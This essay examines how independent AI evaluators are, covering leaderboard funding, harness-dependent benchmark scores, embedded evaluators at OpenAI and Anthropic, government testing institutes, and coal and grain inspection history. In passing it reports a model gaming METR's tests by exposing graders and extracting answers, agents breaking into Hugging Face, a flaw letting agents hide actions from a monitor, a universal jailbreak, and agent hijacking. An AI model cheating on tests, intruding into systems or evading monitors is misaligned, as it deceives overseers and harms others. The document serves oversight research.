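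The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use rather than by subscription, which makes the income easier to lose because a dissatisfied developer can order fewer tests. At that level of revenue, any customer spending more than $15 million a year would pass the threshold of 15% of revenue common in other professions.

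In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, writes that visitors' votes help to sustain "a free and independent platform". Arena's revenue pays for a free public service, and Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work. Its product would also lose much of its value if developers stopped believing the rankings. None of this rules out a conflict of interest. Arena ranks its customers against each other and against companies that buy nothing, and it decides how often each model appears, when to retire it and how to calculate the score. A change to any of these could unintentionally help one customer and hurt another.

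The 2025 dispute produced no evidence that paying customers get better rankings, and it couldn't have, because Arena had nothing to sell at the time. The study would be worth repeating now to compare how often Arena shows models of similar quality from customers and non-customers, but Arena would have to publish a list of its customers first.

Design Arena, a competitor of Arena, has the same business model. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, estimates that Design Arena's annualised revenue reached $60 million in July 2026, mostly from contracts with a few leading AI developers. These developers pay for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and launch-day benchmarking, while the public site is free. The figures are unaudited, but they suggest that Design Arena's income depends even more clearly than Arena's on a few of the companies it ranks.

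### When the method alone moves the number

Two scores can differ widely even when both were reported honestly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules, and the score reflects how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, used the same deliberately plain harness for every company's models.

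In July 2026 OpenAI complained about this harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to reinterpret the game every turn with only brief notes to help it. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the game's record when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead. With those two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

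OpenAI wanted a higher score, but its argument doesn't depend on trusting the company, because it named the settings and anyone with access to the model and the public games could try them. ARC Prize also had a reasonable case. A common harness makes comparisons fairer, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes.

Five weeks later ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on games that it keeps from the public:

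| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. With OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did on the standard harness at maximum effort, and it cost less to run. The 99.9% is the best of six results, but the other five are very close to it. Choosing the best result makes a large difference only on the standard harness.

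Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, and both figures are correct. The higher one is relevant to a buyer who will use Astra with those features, while the lower one is suited to comparing companies under equal conditions. Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

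Even the human baseline depends on how it is defined. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that people have completed each one. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the measure it uses for models. Neither figure is false, but each organisation quotes the one that suits its argument.

Other harness makers report similar gains. Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's official results. The project ran that test itself and has a harness to promote, so the exact figure deserves little weight until someone else repeats the test.

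METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, had a harder problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one case it hid code in a draft submission to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

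| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. At 11.3 hours, the model would be roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

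No way of scoring the cheating attempts is clearly right. METR usually counts them as failures, which makes sense for a customer who wants honest work but underestimates a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, which is why the interval extends to more than five working years. METR believes the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, so it could probably reduce the cheating by rewording them, but it would then be measuring the model under different conditions.

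METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A company with a stake in the result could have truthfully published only the figure that suited it, and readers would have had no sign of how much the result depended on how cheating was treated.

After its own measurement failed, METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

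### Evidence from inside the company

Outsiders could repeat at least part of the work in all these disputes, but they often can't when a company reports on its own operations. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI systems are speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from companies like itself. Anthropic is right that a score on a public test is weak evidence of whether its engineers now finish their work sooner. But it chooses what to count and which records to use, and it has a stake in the answer. A high figure may impress investors and support its warnings about how fast AI is advancing.

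Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research AI now does, and it used its own models to rate the work. A model can rate far more work than a team of people could, and more consistently, but it may give too much credit to work by similar models. Engineers from outside Anthropic could test for this by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. They would need access to Anthropic's internal records.

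## How independent are the evaluators that AI companies admit?

METR has seen internal records of this kind. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic then removed most of the key evidence from the report that METR published.

METR and a few other organisations now work inside AI companies as embedded evaluators, with access meant to resemble an employee's. Each company chooses its evaluators and negotiates with them over what they may see, whom they may question and what they may publish. Even an evaluator that refuses the company's money depends on the company for access and for permission to publish.

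### From informal pilots to an office in the building

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and became a separate organisation in 2023. The team tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight, correcting people who had taken it for an audit. All the work was under a non-disclosure agreement, so METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Any reassuring result therefore applied to a weaker model than the one OpenAI released.

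METR's access then improved. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning.

METR's right to publish improved more slowly. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI had the right to approve the report and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for secrets and leave the conclusions alone.

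In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six days is hardly enough to find out what a company has overlooked, though it may be enough to establish what happened in one incident.

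METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, also each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities between 21 July and 11 August. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had no right to reveal what it had redacted. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

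The pilot probably made OpenAI's systems safer, since the company learned about real faults from people who were good at finding them. It helped outsiders much less, because they had to take largely on trust how serious the faults were and whether they had been fixed.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed that all leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its models' alignment (whether they behaved as intended). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

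### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's first agreement was with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says that many details of how embedded evaluation will operate are "still being worked out". Four weeks later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological risks.

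Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the third tier.

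The table compares the three arrangements. Dashes, here and in the later table on OpenAI, mark points on which the tables make no claim.

| Anthropic's evaluators | METR | Accenture | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies model access and computing | Anthropic, for now | – |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Tests of models, alignment and safeguards | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons |
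| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | "Comparable to an employee's" in the September plan | Narrow |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Evaluators can speak directly to employees, under the September plan | – |
| Who can redact | Anthropic, in defined categories; METR can object publicly | – | Anthropic, since it must approve publication |
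| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | More limited rights than METR's, as of October | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Other business | None known; critics point to donor ties | Large commercial partnership | – |

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and office space, but they have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Accenture's level of access is less clear. In September, Anthropic described it as comparable to an employee's, but in October the company said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The September description may have been of a plan that Anthropic had not yet carried out.

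Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The daily work may well be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and has no legal duty to keep it, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

### What the redactions left

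METR's November report was an early test of how much the public can learn from such access. Anthropic's safety rules call for stronger precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point and invited METR to examine the claim.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the previous year's, a little below Anthropic's threshold. The uncertainty is far larger than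 that gap, so the evidence behind the estimate matters a great deal.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public report. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

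For this assessment, Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it announced in October limit redactions to narrowly defined categories. The work started two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. A later report under the new terms will be a better test of them.

The notice still makes this report more informative than the summary of the OpenAI pilot, whose readers cannot know whether something important is missing. But readers can't treat a redaction as a sign of a bad result, because Anthropic may only be protecting information from competitors. The evidence that would best show how Anthropic speeds up its research is also what a competitor would most want.

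In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Cotra works at METR but was writing in her own name. She said that companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger. Readers can accept an evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence if the method is settled, but while experts still disagree about how to interpret the evidence, other experts need to see it too. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

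Even when an evaluator has no conflict of interest, its results may not apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that they do.

### Money, friends and business partners

On the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

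Accenture has trouble meeting the condition about other business. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude so that they could help other companies use it. Accenture also sells a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture projects its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, will more than double in the coming year. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, its consultants would have to explain the fault to clients they had recommended Claude to.

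Involving Accenture still has advantages. Its staff see how businesses use AI, which researchers at a small non-profit may not, and it is large enough to expand quickly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, while METR, which is large for an independent evaluator, raised $71 million in six months. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

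Anthropic's fees are unlikely to reach the 10% or 15% of Accenture's income that would cause concern in other professions. But the evaluators work for Faculty, which may come to depend on this contract. The agreement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will work with other AI developers in similar roles. Faculty would then depend less on Anthropic but more on the AI industry as a whole.

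METR, by contrast, appears to meet all three of the letter's conditions. METR says it accepts no compensation for assessing risks. It takes no donations from the AI companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, Pew Charitable Trusts and organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risks.

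Critics of METR's independence point to its personal and indirect ties to AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and other staff have come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter, claims that Anthropic shares help to fund the philanthropic organisations of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which in turn support METR. Moskovitz and his wife moved the shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations, replied that the shares had not literally gone to it, and Moskovitz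 says he gets no personal benefit from them. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but says it has not evaluated whether it is true.

Even if Bass is right about where the money came from, the money would affect METR's work only if METR expected its donors to give less after a report that hurt Anthropic. Protos reports no evidence of this. The donors' beliefs may matter as much as their investments. People who give because they think AI is dangerous may prefer an evaluator that finds danger. On a hazard test, that preference would push the results the opposite way from a financial stake in Anthropic. But both pressures can also favor the same result. A finding that Anthropic's research is accelerating fast, for instance, would please a donor who is worried about AI and also one who wants Anthropic to look ahead of its rivals. The finding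 could still be right, but its appeal to both donors is a reason to want the evidence made public.

METR depends on AI companies most obviously for access to their models and for the free tokens its tests use. The number of tokens affects the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator that refused free tokens and couldn't afford to buy enough would underestimate dangerous abilities, and the developer would benefit from the error. METR is probably right to accept free tokens, but a company unhappy with METR could stop providing them.

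### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo looks for deception and other covert misbehaviour in models, Transluce studies how well tests of AI behaviour work, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it runs. The newsletter thezvi reproduces much of OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements.

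| OpenAI's assessors | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | – | METR's donors | – | – |
| Scope | Four claims about covert misbehaviour | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets priorities within it | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Saved versions of the model, and records of its attempts and of monitoring | Selected models, alignment tests, results and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
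| Staff interviews | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | – | Pre-approved researchers | – |
| Who can redact | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Publication | Two reports, including questions it could not assess | Findings, after redaction | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
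| Other business | – | Free model access and tokens | – | OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company |

These projects are useful. Apollo, for example, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has already happened inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's earlier work on GPT-5.5 shows why this takes inside access. Apollo created a situation in which the model understood that a high score might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found signs in 52% of the samples that it suspected a test of its alignment, which the answers alone could not have revealed and which makes them less reassuring.

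But the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

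Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four agreements covers this. An assessor could evaluate one training run very well without learning that OpenAI had skipped a promised safeguard on another.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge from September. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which commits signatories to less than Altman asked for.

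Companies also have a legitimate reason to restrict outsiders. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its staff could accidentally carry secrets from one to the other. OpenAI could deal with much of this risk by controlling what information assessors take out. Controlling whom an assessor may talk to is harder to justify, because approved staff usually know which subjects their employer would rather avoid.

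Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose Apollo worked under the same rule at Alder, and an engineer there mentioned that Heron's monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks. Apollo could search the logs if it had access to them. Otherwise it would have to ask Alder to confirm the story. If Alder declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

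The rule protects a company from gossip and engineers' mistakes, but it also lets the company's lawyers decide on the most sensitive findings. OpenAI's lawyers have reason to be cautious because California sued the company the same week over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A lawyer might well refuse to attest to a true statement that could end up in court.

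Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as independent assessment. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, which thezvi compares to contract work. In ISO/IEC's terms, this would be first-party work if OpenAI controls it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the prospect of another such offer could still influence it.

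OpenAI also influences how outsiders run their tests. It asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. On a test of dangerous capabilities, this probably works against OpenAI's interest, because better tools tend to raise the score. For comparisons between companies, OpenAI recommends a shared harness and gives the open-source version of Codex as an example. Rivals could reasonably object to Codex, since OpenAI presumably developed it with its own models in mind.

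### The three dismissals

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety while it was still negotiating with the assessors. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

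Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the three shared and what the policy allowed. Both accounts could be true, because an employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has approved may be helping the evaluator and breaking a rule on sensitive information at the same time. Each side also has a reason to favour its own version, since OpenAI wants to appear open to scrutiny and the former employees want to clear their names.

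The dismissals could affect evaluations whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If that is true of even a few people, assessors will hear less and may not notice. All three later described the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

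OpenAI could settle much of the matter by publishing a rule on what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Under the current agreement, an unapproved employee cannot talk to Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

### Governments as measurers

A government institute doesn't need fees from the companies it tests. The two best-known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But both test American companies' models under voluntary agreements, so they depend on the companies for access, as METR does.

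When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on many requests. It worked on all the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI says that it fixed the problem and that outside testers confirmed the fix. However, AISI was unable to run proper tests of the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). METR had the same problem with GPT-4, which OpenAI changed after METR tested it. AISI is a government institute with far more expertise, but it still had no power to make OpenAI wait.

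OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more successful case. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but when they combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, they could take control of the computer systems the agent was using in about half of their attempts. OpenAI had good reason to want such flaws found before criminals could use them, so its interests were close to the public's in this case, though they are less so when a bad result would delay a release.

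Britain also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and American officials want their companies to stay ahead of China's. An institute that embarrassed a company might therefore lose its government's goodwill as well as its access. That risk doesn't seem to have stopped AISI from reporting the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if an institute decided not to run a test.

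CAISI has a different stake when it evaluates DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. It is part of the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls on AI chips and promotes American exports. A low score for a Chinese model helps American companies sell theirs, and evidence that the model is dangerous supports restrictions on it. CAISI therefore has little reason to be lenient with DeepSeek, and it doesn't need the company's permission to test a model that anyone can download. It is closer to an opposed party, as Cohere was in the leaderboard dispute.

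An evaluator opposed to the developer can also choose the test conditions, so readers should check whether the Chinese and American models had the same tools, number of attempts and safeguards. A downloaded model may lack the filters that the company uses in its online service. Other researchers can repeat CAISI's public tests on DeepSeek's published weights, but they can't repeat tests with secret questions, which are often needed to measure a model's ability to help with hacking or biological weapons.

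A company that sees an evaluator's secret questions could train its next model on them. Google DeepMind has tried a technique that hides the questions from the company whose model is being tested. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies. An evaluator with this protection needs to trust the developer less, but it still needs to know that it is testing the model the company will release.

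## What do markets that weighed coal, grain and metal teach?

An evaluator who tests one version of a model while the company releases another is in much the same position as an American grain inspector of the 1970s. The inspector could grade a sample correctly and still certify the wrong grain when the company loading the ship slipped worse grain past the sampler. Coal miners and gold refiners also depended on measurements made by the other party to a sale, and each trade found its own remedy.

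It is easy to draw the wrong lesson from such cases, since a remedy for coal may depend on something that coal has and AI lacks. Four questions help to show whether a comparison holds:

1. Is the quantity well defined, so that competent people using the same procedure get nearly the same figure?
2. Can someone else measure the same sample again?
3. Is there an opposed party, someone who loses when the figure errs in the measurer's favour, and can that party act?
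4. Does the measurer keep its post after an unwelcome result?

### The miners' man at the scales

In the nineteenth century, British coal owners paid many miners by the weight of coal they dug. A miner filled a tub underground, and the owner's staff weighed it at the surface, where he couldn't see the scale. The staff could also reject a tub as badly filled and pay the miner nothing for it, and unscrupulous owners made a habit of this.

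Once a miner's tub of coal had gone into a wagon with everyone else's, nobody could weigh it again, so a miner who distrusted the scale needed someone there to watch it. In 1860, Parliament gave the miners at each pit the right to appoint a checkweigher to do this. Scottish Shale's *Checkweighman* describes the job in shale mines, where the checkweigher was also called the "justiceman". He recorded each miner's tubs in his own book and agreed the weights with the owner's weigher.

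The 1860 law was seriously flawed because miners had to choose a checkweigher who already worked at the pit, so an owner could get rid of him by sacking him. This happened to John Normansell at Barnsley, and his union had to go to court to get him back. Other owners fenced off the weights so the checkweigher couldn't see them clearly.

Parliament strengthened the right with the *Coal Mines Regulation Act, 1887* (Irish Statute Book), which required owners to pay for the actual weight of coal. Section 13 let miners station "a person" at the scale without requiring him to work at the mine. He could test the scale and check the weight of the empty tubs, but he couldn't interfere with the weighing, which went on without him if he was away. To remove him, an owner had to convince a court that the man had obstructed the mine or overstepped his role. If the court removed him, the miners could appoint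 someone else.

A tub had a well-defined weight, but the weight of the coal in it was harder to define because owners and miners could agree on deductions for stones. The law therefore let the miners station a checkweigher wherever the owner's staff decided the deductions. Senior judges still disagreed about which mineral the owner had to pay for. Regulators have a similar problem when they decide which computing counts as training.

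The miners paid the checkweigher. Under section 14 in the Irish Statute Book, a checkweigher elected by a majority in a ballot could claim a share of his wages from every miner at the pit who was paid by weight, including those who had voted against him or arrived later. This stopped anyone from benefiting while leaving others to pay. At a pit with 300 such miners, a checkweigher on a miner's wage would have cost each of them a three-hundredth of his pay. He was worth hiring if the owner would otherwise have under-recorded each ton by more than about seven and a half pounds.

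Owners still found a way round the law. Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, records an 1891 question about Lanarkshire owners who refused to accept the miners' choice and threatened to close their pits if the miners insisted. Scotland's highest civil court had held that this was legal. In 1893 the Lord Advocate, the government's senior Scottish lawyer, agreed that existing law had "not effectively secured" the miners' right, according to Hansard. An Act of 1894 in the Irish Statute Book made it an offence for an owner to influence the appointment by threats, bribes or notice of dismissal, 34 years after miners had first won the right.

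The *Coal Mines (Weighing of Minerals) Act, 1905* dealt with more practical obstacles by requiring owners to give the checkweigher a shelter, a desk and enough weights to test the scale. A right to observe the weighing is much less useful without shelter or a way to check the scale.

It is unclear how much more accurate the weighing became. The owners' long resistance suggests that checkweighers were costing them money, but owners had another reason to dislike them. Many checkweighers became union organisers, since the job called for someone who was good with figures and hard to intimidate.

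### How bad grain got a good grade

American traders buy and sell grain by grade, so a buyer in Japan doesn't have to inspect it before it is shipped. In the mid-1970s, No. 1 corn had to weigh at least 56 pounds a bushel and contain no more than 14% moisture and 3% damaged kernels. No. 2 corn could contain up to 15.5% moisture and 5% damaged kernels. A grade is less well defined than a weight because inspectors have to judge the condition of individual kernels.

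The Department of Agriculture set these standards and licensed the inspectors, but the inspectors worked for 111 state agencies, trade groups and private firms, which charged fees for inspections. After a series of criminal cases, Congress asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine the system. GAO's *Assessment Of The National Grain Inspection System*, published in February 1976, found that grain company officials held four of the seven seats on one private agency's board. The board appointed the agency's chief inspector, and the agency inspected grain for three of those companies.

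The law barred inspectors from having a financial interest in grain companies, but didn't stop grain companies from having one in inspection agencies. A rule that stops AI auditors from holding shares in developers would leave the same gap unless it also stopped developers from owning or governing the auditors.

Some companies cheated during sampling. At one grain elevator, a warehouse that loads ships, an automatic sampler took grain from the conveyor belt every 27 seconds. Employees timed the release of low-quality grain so that it would pass between samples. Several pleaded guilty.

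Inspectors had to keep half of each sample for between 4 and 90 days so that someone could grade it again. Regrading could expose bad grading but not the trick with the sampler, because the half they kept was as unrepresentative as the half they graded. The grain was soon mixed with other grain, so nobody could take a fresh sample. In the same way, re-marking Heron's saved answers wouldn't show whether Alder had tested the version it released.

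When federal supervisors regraded samples, they disagreed with the licensed inspectors about 10% of the time in routine checks and 20% on appeal. Neither figure is a reliable error rate for the whole system, because appeals tended to involve borderline cases and inspectors sometimes chose which samples the supervisor saw in routine checks. The figures also don't distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. The supervisors regraded only 2.6% of inspections, while Canadian officials told GAO that they checked about one sample in six before issuing the certificate.

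Grain companies could gain from errors in both directions, as AI developers can. An elevator usually paid for arriving grain by the weight it recorded, and it charged foreign buyers by the weight it recorded when it loaded the ship. It therefore gained from a low reading at arrival and a high one at loading. Investigators found both kinds of cheating. One elevator frequently deducted 100 pounds from arriving railcars, and in another case company policy was to load ships with less grain than the certificate stated.

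GAO also compared the shipper's and the destination's weights for 514 barges bound for a port on the Gulf of Mexico. The shipper's weight was higher for 365 barges and lower for 149. Random errors in the scales would have produced a nearly even split. Theft and leaks may explain some of the difference, so these figures are weaker evidence of cheating than the guilty pleas.

Foreign buyers could weigh and test the grain when it arrived, but by then they had usually paid according to the American certificate. American agricultural attachés told GAO that they lacked the authority and expertise to investigate buyers' complaints. Many buyers bought more grain from other countries instead, and a few stopped buying American grain. These lost sales eventually gave Congress a reason to act, but they did little for buyers who had already paid for bad cargoes.

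GAO recommended an almost entirely federal system. The Department of Agriculture preferred to keep the existing structure with tougher penalties and better supervision. In October 1976, Congress compromised with *Public Law 94-582*, which created the Federal Grain Inspection Service within the department.

The main change was at the ports, where federal inspectors, or state agencies under their supervision, took over inspection. The law also requires official weighing of exported grain; weighing had previously been outside the inspection system. Inland, 31 private agencies were still working in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Grain Standards Act* (2025). With limited exceptions, each has an area to itself, partly to prevent "grade shopping" between agencies. This also gives each agency enough business to keep qualified staff.

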